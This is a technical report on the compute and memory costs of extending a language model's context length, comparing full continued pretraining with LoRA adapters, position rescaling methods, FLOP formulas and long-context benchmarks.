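# The cost of extending a language model's context length: continued pretraining compared with adapters

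## What context extension is and how its cost is counted

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next token is. A token is a whole word or a fragment of one. A model's context length is the largest number of tokens it can attend to at once. By Freeburg's count in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), *Moby-Dick* without its chapter headings is 283,267 tokens long. A model with a context length of 8,192 can hold about one thirty-fifth of the novel, and text outside that stretch has no influence on the next token.

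Some current models could hold the whole book several times over. Claude Fable 5.2, from the company Anthropic, has a listed context length of one million tokens, according to EconoTimes' *NEAR AI Catalog Entry Gives Claude Fable 5.2...* (2026). The start-up Subquadratic gives four million for its newest model in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). Developers who publish their methods nonetheless begin with short text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a family of open models, describes a rise from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens in four steps, all of them at the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) starts from 4,096 tokens and goes through 32K to 128K. (K stands for 1,024 here, so 32K is 32,768.)

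Context extension is further training or adjustment that lets an already trained model use a longer context. A developer can train all the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, on long text, or freeze them and train a small set of added weights. The two methods differ in cost, and possibly in how well the resulting model uses the longer context.

### Attention, and why training starts short

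Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design in which a stack of layers repeatedly revises a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. The part of a layer that lets one token draw on others is attention. From each token's vector the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token with the keys of the others to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one (the softmax function does this), and mixes the values in those proportions. In the notation that Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, use:

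Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of one query or key.

Every token needs a score against every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, gives this quadratic growth as the reason for keeping long sequences to the end of pretraining, when the largest model went from 8K to 128K in six stages. *Longformer* (2020), which describes an early transformer for long documents, gives an older reason that concerns learning more than cost. It found that a model needs many updates on nearby context before it can learn to use distant context, so training doubled the length at each phase and left the slow phases for last. Most text is also short. Freeburg mentions a web corpus whose median document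 has 244 tokens, compared with 77,297 in a corpus of books.

Pretraining at a shorter context length appears to reduce long-context performance slightly. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion weights on the same data and extended them all in the same way. Pretraining at 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 lowered scores on a long-context benchmark after extension by one to two points out of 100.

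### Why a model fails beyond its trained length

Attention scores as described so far ignore word order. Most current models supply it through rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. RoPE splits the d numbers of each query and key into d/2 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair j of a token at position m turns by

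m × θ(j), where θ(j) = b^(−2j/d) and j runs from 0 to d/2 − 1.

The number b is the base, usually 10,000. The rotations of a query at position m and a key at position n partly cancel in their attention score, so the score depends on position only through the difference m − n. A model should therefore learn what "forty tokens back" means once and apply it anywhere in a text.

The slow pairs cause the problem. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, has d = 128 and a trained length of 4,096. Its fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle every six or seven tokens, so training covers every angle many times. Its slowest pair would need about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle, and it turns by only 27 degrees across 4,096 tokens. At a distance of 32,768 tokens it would reach 217 degrees, and the angles between 27 and 217 degrees never occurred for that pair in training. In total,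 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a circle within the trained length. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) identifies such pairs as the ones for which longer distances fall outside what the model has learned.

A model fails abruptly when its input exceeds the trained length. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) fitted a typical attention score as a function of distance. The score stayed within about ±1 up to 2,048 tokens, the trained length of the first LLaMA models, but could pass 8,000 just beyond. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 7 to over 1,000, as bad as in an untrained model. The model also loses the ability to use nearby text, so it gets a question at position 3,000 wrong even if the answer is at position 2,900. This happens because the softmax divides a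 fixed total of attention among all tokens, and a few very large scores for distant tokens can take nearly all of it.

Training on longer text without touching the rotations helps surprisingly little. Chen and colleagues tried it for more than 10,000 steps, and the usable length moved from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. A recent comparison points the same way. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three extension runs from a trained length of 8,192. At 64K tokens the run with unchanged rotations scored 0.33 on the benchmark RULER, while the best run with adjusted rotations reached 0.64. (A fault in the prompt format depressed the scores, so the order is more reliable than the figures.)

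### Position rescaling

The remedy is to change the rotation frequencies so that long distances produce familiar angles. Position interpolation, the method of Chen and colleagues, does this by squeezing the positions. If f(x, m) is the rotated form of a vector x at position m, L the trained length and L′ the new one, the model uses

f′(x, m) = f(x, m × L / L′).

To extend the context from 4K to 32K tokens, position interpolation divides every position by eight. The token at position 32,000 gets the rotation that position 4,000 used to have, so no angle is larger than those in training. But neighbouring tokens are then only an eighth of a step apart, so the fast-rotating pairs of dimensions distinguish their order less clearly.

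Later methods try to leave the fast pairs mostly unchanged. NTK (neural tangent kernel) scaling leaves the fastest pair alone, slows the slowest by the full factor of eight, and slows the pairs in between by intermediate amounts. Raising the base b has much the same effect. The developers of A.X K2 raised it from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and with that base the slowest pair in the Llama 2 example would turn little more than two degrees over 32,768 tokens. YaRN sorts the pairs by how many times they turn within the trained length. In the setting that Peng and colleagues recommend for Llama models, it fully interpolates pairs that complete less than one turn, leaves those that complete more than 32 unchanged, and blends the two treatments for pairs in between. It also adjusts the sharpness of the softmax by a constant. Developers sometimes combine these methods. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report*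 (2026) pairs a base of 8 million with YaRN for an extension from 4K to 64K.

All of this adds very little computation. Position interpolation adds no weights and leaves the architecture unchanged. Peng and colleagues point out that YaRN has no overhead in training or inference, because the program computes the rotations once and reuses them. Applying the rotations is a negligible part of attention's computation, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026).

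How well rescaling works without training depends on how far the context is stretched. Doubling it seems to do little harm. A.X K2 went from 128K to 256K with only a larger YaRN factor and still retrieved planted facts well. At a factor of four, Chen and colleagues used rescaling to reduce LLaMA 7B's perplexity from above 1,000 to below 20, still far worse than the original model's 7.2 at its own length. After 200 steps of training, the extended model had overtaken the original, and after 1,000 its perplexity was 6.95 on 8,192 tokens. Lu and colleagues likewise found that rescaled models tend to degrade without further training. Almost all of the cost of context extension therefore comes from the training that follows rescaling.

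### The two routes

Continued pretraining means training a model further on raw text with the same objective as before, predicting the next token. In this report, it always means training every weight (full-parameter training). Bertsch and colleagues describe continued pretraining, combined with a change to the position encoding, as the typical way to extend context.

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. LongLoRA, a 2023 context-extension method, combines LoRA with a few other trainable parts and a sparse form of attention that takes less compute during training. People began using adapters for context extension when position interpolation appeared. A blogger known as kaiokendev published the idea of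 position interpolation just before Chen and colleagues released their paper on it in June 2023, and hobbyists who tried it reported that training with LoRA seemed to work too.

Adapters can need much less hardware than training all of a model's weights. Chen and colleagues used 32 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) to extend LLaMA 7B to 8,192 tokens with all weights trained. Pawar, Tonmoy and colleagues (2024), in *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques*, list LongQLoRA, a relative of LongLoRA that extends Llama 2 7B to the same length on a single V100, an older GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory. The comparison is loose, because Llama 2 starts from 4,096 tokens and LLaMA from 2,048, and Chen and colleagues note that fewer GPUs would do in some cases. It also doesn't measure how well the two models use their 8,192 tokens.

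### The parts of the bill

The computing work of an extension run follows from one identity:

total compute = token budget × compute per token

The token budget is the total number of tokens in the extension stage, including those from short documents. Compute per token is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs, needed for each token. It rises with the length of the training sequences because of attention. Multiplying the two gives the compute for one stage, and adding up the stages gives the total for a run. Apertus 1.5 trained on 50 to 63 billion tokens at each of its four lengths. Its developers halved the number of sequences per batch whenever they doubled the length, which kept the number of tokens per batch constant, but a token in the last stage still took more compute than one in the first. Dividing the total compute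 by the rate a GPU achieves in practice gives GPU-hours, and multiplying those by the hourly rental price gives the cost in money.

Of the two factors, the token budget varies far more. Lu and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B to 32K with one billion tokens, while Meta used about 800 billion to extend the largest Llama 3 model to 128K. Judging the cost of a context extension requires knowing both factors.

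The product does not account for memory, which determines how many GPUs a run needs at once, however short the run is. According to *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024), one H100, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, can train Llama 3 8B on sequences of at most 64K tokens, even with a single sequence at a time. For longer sequences, the developers had to split each one across several GPUs, a technique called context parallelism. Chen and colleagues also give memory as the main reason for their large GPU counts. A run that needs only a few hundred GPU-hours in total may therefore still be out of reach for a small laboratory with one GPU.

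Context extension also requires long documents, which buying more chips does not provide. The Apertus developers, who train on images as well as text, could not find enough image documents of the right length for the training stages at 32K, 65K and 131K tokens.

### Measuring whether an extension worked

The cheapest measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it) ),

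and lower is better. A perplexity of 7 corresponds to a choice among seven equally likely tokens. It needs no questions and no grading, only text. But few tokens in a text depend on anything far away. When Chen and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B, extended to 32,768 tokens, sixteen times as much of a book to draw on, its perplexity fell from 7.23 to 6.77. An average over thousands of tokens can hide the few that matter, an argument that *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) takes over from earlier work.

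Researchers disagree on how much this weakens perplexity as a measure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies in which the perplexity of different models on long text did not track their comprehension of it. Lu and colleagues, who held the base model and training data fixed and varied only the extension method, found a strong correlation between perplexity and task performance. Both findings can be true if perplexity can rank extensions of one model but not different models. Bertsch and colleagues found that, across 26 models with different architectures, the training loss at the end of extension (the logarithm of perplexity, on training text) accounted for only 6% of the variation in long-context scores. Lu and colleagues also make an exception to their correlation for some methods that approximate attention, a class in which they include LongLoRA.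 Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence when comparing adapters with continued pretraining.

The needle test is more specific. Its package page, *Needle In A Haystack*, describes placing a random fact in a long text, asking the model to retrieve it, and repeating this for different depths and lengths. When extending Llama 3's context, Meta moved to the next length only once the model solved the test perfectly and had recovered its performance on short text. Most long-context models now pass, so the test is useful for catching a failed extension but poor at distinguishing between good ones.

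*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a harder successor to the plain needle test, with 13 synthetic tasks that can take any length. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025) classifies eight as needle tasks, some with several needles or with decoys. In two others, the model must find the most common words in a long list. Two more require it to answer a question from one paragraph among many, and the last requires it to follow a chain of variables (X2 = X1, X3 = X2 and so on) back to a value. The 17 models tested in 2024 all had an advertised context length of 32K or more. Nearly all had almost perfect scores on the plain needle test, but only half did as well on RULER at 32K as Llama 2 7B did at 4K. Subquadratic has since reported 92.6% for SubQ Savant at four million tokens.

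*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to real use, with seven categories of task at lengths up to 128K tokens: question answering over long documents, summarization, answering from retrieved passages, ranking passages, writing with citations, learning a task from many examples, and synthetic recall. Its prompts include worked examples, so it can also test base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Context extension usually produces a model of this kind. Across 59 models, needle scores did not reliably predict performance on the other tasks, and the categories correlated only weakly with one another, so a method that does well at recall may do badly at summarization.

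Scores on these benchmarks also depend on the base model. The 26 models in Bertsch and colleagues' study had the same pretraining data and the same 10-billion-token extension, but their HELMET scores at 32K ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Architecture alone caused this spread, which is large enough to hide the difference between two extension methods when they are tested on different base models.

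## How sequence length raises the compute per token

When a developer trains every weight of a model, each token costs about

6N + 6 × L × d × s FLOPs.

N is the number of weights, L the number of layers, s the length of the training sequences, and d the model's width, which is how many numbers it keeps for each token. In the attention formula above, d was instead the length of a single query or key. The two differ because each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 heads with queries of 128 numbers each, for a width of 4,096. Only the second term contains s, so how much a longer context raises the compute per token depends on how large that term is compared with 6N.

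### Where the two terms come from

Nearly all the weights of a transformer sit in matrices that multiply a token's vector. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a token forward through a model with N weights takes 2N FLOPs. Training then works backward through the layers to compute how a small change in each weight would alter the error. At every matrix this takes two products of the same size as the forward one, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the matrix's inputs, which the layer below needs. The backward pass therefore adds 4N, for a total of 6N. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this step by step. Freezing weights removes at most the weight gradients, which are a third of this term, and doesn't reduce the attention term. In a mixture-of-experts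 model, which sends each token through only a few of many blocks of weights, N counts only the weights that the token uses.

N includes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. The rest of attention is work on pairs of tokens. A layer scores each pair by multiplying the query and key element by element and summing the products, which takes 2d FLOPs across all heads. Weighting the value and adding it to the output takes another 2d. The backward pass again takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, so training takes 12d FLOPs per pair in each layer. The softmax adds so little that *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open model for code, omits it when deriving the same formula.

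The number of pairs depends on the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token of a sequence has one key available and the last has s, so the average is (s + 1)/2. *MassAlloc Attention* (2026) uses the same figure. Rounding it to s/2 and multiplying by 12d and the number of layers, L, gives 6 × L × d × s.

The halving applies only if the software skips the masked pairs. A program that computes the whole square of scores and then discards half of it needs 12 × L × d × s. Published formulas differ in which case they count. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the widely used formula by Kaplan and colleagues fits causal attention, while those by Hoffmann and colleagues and by Narayanan and colleagues cover the full square. FlashAttention, the standard program for computing attention in blocks, does slightly more work than the halved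 formula counts, because it saves memory by not storing the scores and recomputes them in the backward pass. *MassAlloc Attention* includes this recomputation, and its terms add up to about 7 × L × d × s.

### A model with eight billion weights

A model with the shape of Llama 3 8B has N = 8 billion, L = 32 and d = 4,096. Per token, its weight term is 48 billion FLOPs at any sequence length, and its attention term is 786,432 FLOPs multiplied by the sequence length.

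| Sequence length | Weights (billion FLOPs per token) | Attention (billion FLOPs per token) | Total | Attention's share | Total relative to 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 48.0 | 6.4 | 54.4 | 12% | 1.0 |
| 64K | 48.0 | 51.5 | 99.5 | 52% | 1.8 |
| 128K | 48.0 | 103.1 | 151.1 | 68% | 2.8 |
| 512K | 48.0 | 412.3 | 460.3 | 90% | 8.5 |

Lengthening sequences from 8K to 128K tokens, a factor of 16, multiplies the compute per token by 2.8, much less than one might expect from the word "quadratic". *LongLoRA* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2023) states that the attention layers need 16 times as much computation when training at a length of 8,192 tokens as at 2,048. That ratio is per sequence, and the longer sequence contains four times as many tokens, so attention compute per token rises by a factor of four. Total compute per token for a 7B Llama model rises by about 12%.

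The two terms are equal when s = N / (L × d), which is about 61,000 tokens here, or about 52,000 with the recomputed scores included. Well beyond that point, doubling the sequence length nearly doubles the compute per token.

The break-even length grows with the width of the model. In a typical transformer, N is about 16 × L × d², so attention uses as much compute as everything else when the sequence length is about 16 times the width. *How To Scale Your Model* gives eight times the width because its count includes the masked half of attention. By the causal count, which leaves that half out, a model with a width of 8,192 would break even at about 131,000 tokens. Small models break even at much shorter lengths. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), an exact count for a model with half a billion weights shows attention using 18.8% of the compute at 4,096 tokens, three times its share in the 8B example at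 the same length. A laboratory that tests an extension recipe on a small model will therefore overestimate how steeply compute per token rises with length on a large one.

### Checking the formula

Chen, Qian and colleagues profiled Llama 2 7B with a tool that traces every operation in the forward pass and adds up the FLOPs. Full attention made up 24.5% of the total at 8,192 tokens and 72.2% at 65,536, compared with 14% and 57% from the formula. The whole difference arises because the tool counts all pairs of tokens, including those the causal mask excludes. Its count for attention at 8,192 tokens, 35.2 trillion FLOPs, is exactly what the full square of pairs requires. Changing the 6 in the formula's attention term to 12 reproduces both of the tool's shares.

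Measured training times are closer to the causal count than to the full-square count. The same researchers trained all of the model's weights for 1,000 steps on eight A100 GPUs, with 64 sequences per step. This took 7.4 hours at 8,192 tokens, 16.3 at 16,384 and 39.8 at 32,768. Each doubling of the sequence length also doubled the number of tokens, so the time per token rose by 10% from 8K to 16K and by 34% from 8K to 32K. The causal formula predicts rises of 14% and 42%, and the full-square formula predicts 25% and 74%. The profile's 72.2% is therefore correct for the full square, but good software computes only half of it.

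Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, provide a cleaner test because they held the number of tokens fixed. They pretrained models of four sizes from scratch at seven sequence lengths from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Every run used 10 billion tokens (four passes over 2.5 billion tokens of books from Project Gutenberg). Each run took 9,537 steps with about 1.05 million tokens per batch, so batches of longer sequences contained fewer of them. The table gives the average GPU-hours at five of the lengths and compares the measured increase from 512 to 32,768 with the increase the formula predicts.

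| Model and GPU | 512 | 2K | 8K | 16K | 32K | Measured rise | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20M, A100 | 4.77 | 4.91 | 5.52 | 6.40 | 8.17 | 1.7× | 2.6× |
| 55M, A100 | 8.23 | 8.49 | 10.53 | 13.22 | 18.54 | 2.3× | 2.8× |
| 259M, A100 | 27.90 | 30.13 | 40.72 | 55.04 | 83.44 | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| 750M, H100 | 35.87 | 35.81 | 53.72 | 73.36 | 118.13 | 3.3× | 2.5× |

The 259M model matches the predicted rise almost perfectly, but this is partly luck. Its N includes the table that turns each input token into a vector, which the model looks up rather than multiplies. Leaving that table out raises the prediction to 3.3. The smallest models rise much less than predicted, probably because much of their running time goes on moving data and starting operations, which a FLOP count doesn't include. The 750M model rises more than predicted, most likely because attention used the H100 less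 efficiently than the large matrix multiplications did. The formula is a reasonable guide to the trend, but it can be off by about 30% even for a model of several hundred million weights.

These runs also showed that longer training sequences can make a model worse at short tasks. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested every model on ordinary benchmarks with short inputs. Scores on language understanding and multiple-choice questions peaked at a training length of about 2,048 tokens, and language modeling was best at about 8,192. Beyond those lengths, all of them declined at every model size. The same pattern appeared when the researchers extended 259M-parameter models trained at 512 tokens by training them on 2.5 billion more tokens at each longer length. They suggest that when a model can find the relevant information in its context, it learns to store less of it in its weights. They also note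 that the 128K versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the 65K versions of OLMo 3 score below their short-context counterparts on short tasks, despite more training.

The controlled evidence covers only models with up to 750 million weights, and the pretraining study did not test whether training on longer sequences made models better at long inputs, which is the reason for doing it. The evidence still suggests that training at full length throughout would use compute poorly, even if attention required none.

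### Masking between packed documents

Since most documents are short, developers pack several of them into one training sequence. Under a plain causal mask, the tokens of the last document then attend to every unrelated document before it. The model appears to learn nothing from this extra computation. In a control experiment with their two smallest models, Uzunoglu and colleagues filled long sequences with shuffled 512-token pieces of different books. The loss stayed flat from 512 to 32,768 tokens, whereas coherent text had produced a gain and then a decline.

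A document mask restricts each token's attention to its own document. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) counts n × b pairs for a mask that confines attention to blocks of b tokens, compared with n² for unrestricted attention over n tokens. Adding a causal mask roughly halves both numbers. With a document mask, the attention term per token therefore depends on document length rather than sequence length.

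For the 8B example, a 128K sequence packed with sixteen documents of 8K tokens would take 54 billion FLOPs per token instead of 151 billion, a reduction of 64%. If half the tokens came from documents that fill a whole sequence, the reduction would be 32%. These are upper limits because they assume that the software skips every masked block and that no GPU is idle. A GPU with sixteen short documents finishes early and may have to wait for one with a single long document. The mask doesn't reduce compute for documents that fill the sequence, which context extension needs most.

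### Sliding windows and hybrid attention

In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the nearest w tokens, which takes about 12 × d × w FLOPs per token in each layer, however long the sequence is. Linear attention also keeps the compute per token constant, because it replaces the growing list of keys and values with a summary of fixed size. Neither method reliably finds distant details on its own, so many recent models are hybrids, which use full attention in some layers and a kind that needs less compute in the others.

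If three out of four layers in the 8B example used a window of 2,048 tokens, the compute per token at 128K would fall by about half, from 151 billion FLOPs to 76 billion. The eight layers with full attention would account for almost all of the remaining attention compute, so the quadratic growth would continue at a quarter of its former rate.

Hybrids may be harder to extend. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) pretrained several designs with 376 million to 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens at a 4K context length, then on 5 billion more at 32K. Hybrids with a 128-token window handled inputs beyond their trained length better than hybrids with linear attention before the extension, but worse after it. The extension reduced the windowed models' loss mainly on tokens early in the sequence and hardly at all on later ones. Their weights also changed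 most in the windowed layers, which cannot attend far back regardless of training.

Widening the window during the extension stage helped, and 2,048 tokens was the best of the widths that Liu and colleagues tried for both the 376M and 776M models. In the 8B example at 128K, widening the window from 128 to 2,048 tokens adds only 3% to the compute per token. A training loss that emphasizes tokens that depend on distant text improved results further, and with both changes the windowed hybrids became competitive with one of the linear-attention designs.

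Comparisons between released models suggest that full attention still has an advantage at long lengths. *CWM* reports that when the context grew from 32K to 128K, the RULER score of Qwen3-32B, which uses full attention in every layer, fell from 94.4 to 85.6. The scores of two hybrid models fell further, from 91.1 to 66.0 for Gemma-3-27B and from 84.3 to 69.7 for CWM itself. The three models also differ in training data and in many other ways, so attention may explain only part of the gap.

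A newer alternative is to learn which tokens should attend to one another. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) splits attention into eight columns, each with its own weights. A learned router sends each token to some of the columns, and tokens attend only to others in the same column. The number of columns per token rises from three in the first block of layers to all eight in the last, so attention in the last block still covers the whole sequence. When the researchers extended their models' context from 4K to as much as 64K tokens, the design kept its lead over a standard mixture-of-experts model at equal numbers of tokens. At equal compute, the lead grew with length. The largest model in the study used one billion weights per token.

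These designs are mainly a choice for whoever pretrains the model. A developer who extends a finished model that uses full attention usually keeps it, but can restrict attention just for the extension training, as LongLoRA does with shifted sparse attention.

### Lengthening in stages

A developer who raises the sequence length in stages uses the most compute per token only in the last stage. Apertus 1.5, for instance, was trained on roughly equal numbers of tokens at 32K, 64K, 128K and 256K. For the 8B example, such a schedule would average 145 billion FLOPs per token, 43% less than the 254 billion per token needed to train at 256K throughout.

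Training in stages of increasing length saves compute only if tokens in the early stages replace tokens at full length. A 32K sequence contains no example of a dependency across 200,000 tokens, so a model may need a certain number of tokens at 256K regardless, in which case the earlier stages add compute. There is some evidence that the replacement works. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite three studies in which moving from short to long sequences recovered long-context ability more efficiently than training at the maximum length throughout.

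The largest compute saving from shorter sequences comes in pretraining, which uses far more tokens than extension. Training the 8B model at 8K instead of 128K takes 64% less compute per token.

### Short sequences with skipped positions

The most radical way to save compute is to train only on short sequences. *PoSE* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this with positional skip-wise training, which uses short sequences to reproduce the distances between tokens in a long text. To extend LLaMA 7B from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, it cuts each 2,048-token training sequence into two chunks at a random point. The first chunk keeps its position numbers. The method adds the same random number to every position in the second, which might then begin at position 9,000 instead of 1,000. The cut and the added number change with every example, so over many examples the training covers every distance up to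 the target. Position interpolation then scales the position numbers down as usual.

The positions within each chunk remain consecutive, so local text looks much as it did in pretraining. This is essential. An older method that spreads all 2,048 tokens over random positions had a perplexity of 15.16 on government reports at 16K, compared with 4.60 for PoSE and 4.59 for training at full length. On mathematical documents, PoSE was slightly worse than full-length training, at 2.60 compared with 2.53. The PoSE models for 16K and 32K also found a hidden five-digit passkey at least 90% of the time within their target lengths. With position interpolation but no training, accuracy dropped quickly to zero beyond 2,048 tokens.

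With PoSE, the compute for a training step doesn't depend on the target length. Zhu and colleagues measured constant time and memory for PoSE on eight V100 GPUs, while both rose quickly for full-length training. But much of the time saved came from processing fewer tokens. With the same number of sequences per step, a run at 2,048 tokens processes one eighth as many tokens as a run at 16,384. By the formula, the compute per token is only about a fifth lower at 2,048 than at 16,384. The saving per token would be much larger for a 128K target, since the 8B example needs 50 billion FLOPs per token at 2K and 151 billion at 128K.

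Performance suffers at those longer targets. Zhu and colleagues extended LLaMA to 128K with PoSE and YaRN, and its perplexity on books rose from 9.32 with 32K tokens of text to 11.33 with 128K. Perplexity would have fallen if the model had made good use of the additional text, so the extended model could process a 128K input but didn't benefit from most of it. With plain position interpolation, perplexity at 128K was much worse, at 31.18, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark of short everyday scenarios, fell from 77.75 to 66.04.

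A likely cause is that skipping positions reproduces the distances between tokens in a long text but not the number of tokens competing for attention. During training, each query divides its attention among at most 2,048 keys, whereas at 128K it has to pick out the relevant one among 64 times as many. The study tested long-range performance only with perplexity and passkey retrieval, so its results don't show how much this affects harder tasks.

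## Memory and the number of GPUs needed

A training step fails if it needs more memory at once than the GPUs have. Part of the memory it needs depends only on the model and on how many weights the developer trains. The rest grows with the length of the sequence, and standard adapters don't reduce it.

### What fills the memory

A model's weights normally take two bytes each, so the weights of an 8B model take 16 GB. Training adds a gradient for every trained weight and the state of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square, at four bytes each. Most programs also keep a four-byte copy of each weight, because a single update is often too small to change a two-byte number. With two-byte gradients, the total is 2 + 2 + 8 + 4 = 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for the 8B model. *Arctic Long Sequence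 Training* (Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2025) uses four-byte gradients, which raises the total to 18 bytes per weight, or 144 GB. Both totals exceed the 80 GB of memory on an H100.

LoRA needs gradients and optimizer state only for the added weights. A rank-16 adapter (its thin matrices are 16 numbers wide) on every weight matrix in Llama 3 8B's layers has 42 million weights, which take 0.7 GB at 16 bytes each. The frozen model still takes 16 GB. QLoRA reduces this to about 4 GB by storing each frozen weight in four bits and converting it back to 16 bits when a layer uses it.

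Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. Storing all of them is rarely possible with long sequences, so developers use activation checkpointing. The program stores only the input to each layer, discards everything computed inside the layer, and computes it again when the backward pass gets there. The stored inputs take

2 bytes × sequence length × width × number of layers,

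which for the 8B example is about a quarter of a megabyte per token. Tenison, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces*, estimate that checkpointing cut the activations of a model with one billion weights from 13.8 GB to 0.8 GB on sequences of 5,120 tokens. The price is a second forward pass, 2N FLOPs per token on top of the usual 6N. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling to Millions of Tokens with Efficient Long-Context LLM Training*, this often adds up to 30% to a training step.

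The table adds the two parts for a single sequence, in gigabytes.

| | Full-parameter | LoRA | 4-bit QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and optimizer state | 128 | 17 | 5 |
| Stored layer inputs at 64K | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Total at 64K | 145 | 34 | 22 |
| Stored layer inputs at 512K | 137 | 137 | 137 |
| Total at 512K | 265 | 154 | 142 |

LoRA saves 111 GB at both 64K and 512K tokens, but activations take eight times as much memory at the longer length. The saving falls from 77% of total memory to 42% as a result, and the further gain from QLoRA almost disappears. An adapter therefore makes the most difference to hardware needs at moderate lengths.

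These totals are minimums because they leave out the working memory for the layer being recomputed, a few gigabytes of software overhead, and the logits. The logits are the scores the model gives to every entry in its vocabulary at every position. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so at four bytes per score the logits take half a megabyte per token, twice as much as the stored layer inputs.

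### The activations that adapters add

Training an adapter still requires storing activations from the frozen model. The gradient of an adapter in the first layer depends on what every later layer did with its output, so the backward pass has to go through the whole frozen model. *Out of the Memory Barrier* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about adapters in general.

LoRA adds some activations because its thin matrices form a second path beside each frozen matrix. In the one-billion-weight model at 5,120 tokens, Tenison and colleagues put the adapter's weights at 23 MB and its activations at 13.9 GB, about as much as the base model's activations. Checkpointing reduced the activations to 1.3 GB for the adapter and 0.8 GB for the base model. The researchers estimated the adapter's share by comparing the adapted model with the frozen one, so it may include activations that full-parameter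 training would also store. The estimate therefore supports only the conclusion that LoRA does not reduce activation memory. IA3, an adapter with about a fortieth as many trainable weights as LoRA, used slightly more memory in the same study, so the number of trainable weights is a poor guide to memory use.

Tenison and colleagues propose an alternative called LARS, which averages the token vectors of a sequence into one, computes the adapter's correction from that average, and adds the same correction to every token. It used 34% less memory than LoRA at 5,120 tokens, with similar accuracy on reading-comprehension tests. It is probably not useful for context extension, because the average covers the whole sequence. When a model trains to predict the next token, the correction would carry information from later tokens back to earlier ones.

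### Sharding and chunking

Sharding splits the fixed memory requirement across several GPUs. With eight GPUs, each stores one eighth of the weights, gradients and optimizer state, so the 128 GB in the 8B example becomes 16 GB per GPU. Just before using a layer, each GPU fetches the rest of that layer's weights from the others. Developers can also move the optimizer state to the computer's main (CPU) memory, which is slower but much larger.

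Sharding alone doesn't make longer sequences possible, because each GPU still processes its own sequence from beginning to end. Bekman and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a standard setup that combined sharding, checkpointing and optimizer state in CPU memory. It reached 32K tokens whether they used one H100, eight or 32. Better-tuned software had already handled somewhat longer sequences. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024) reports that a 7B model in its setup ran out of memory beyond 80K tokens.

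Much of the 32K limit comes from the memory the logits use. Computing the loss requires holding about two copies of them, or 67 GB at 64K tokens. The loss at one position doesn't depend on the logits at any other, so a program can process a few thousand tokens at a time and get the same result. It computes their logits, works out the loss and gradients, and discards the logits before going on to the next few thousand. At 16K tokens, this lowered peak memory in Bekman and colleagues' test from 50 to 36 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB).

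The same method works for the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. On a 256,000-token input, it reduced the working memory of one such block about tenfold. Attention is harder to split this way because tokens depend on one another. FlashAttention avoids storing the attention scores, but a program can still lose that benefit if it stores a mask with one entry for every pair of tokens, which takes 29 GiB at 125,000 tokens.

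### Splitting one sequence across GPUs

Context parallelism splits each sequence across GPUs. Most of a transformer needs no change because it processes each token independently. In attention, however, a token on the last GPU needs keys and values from all the other GPUs, and there are several ways to deliver them.

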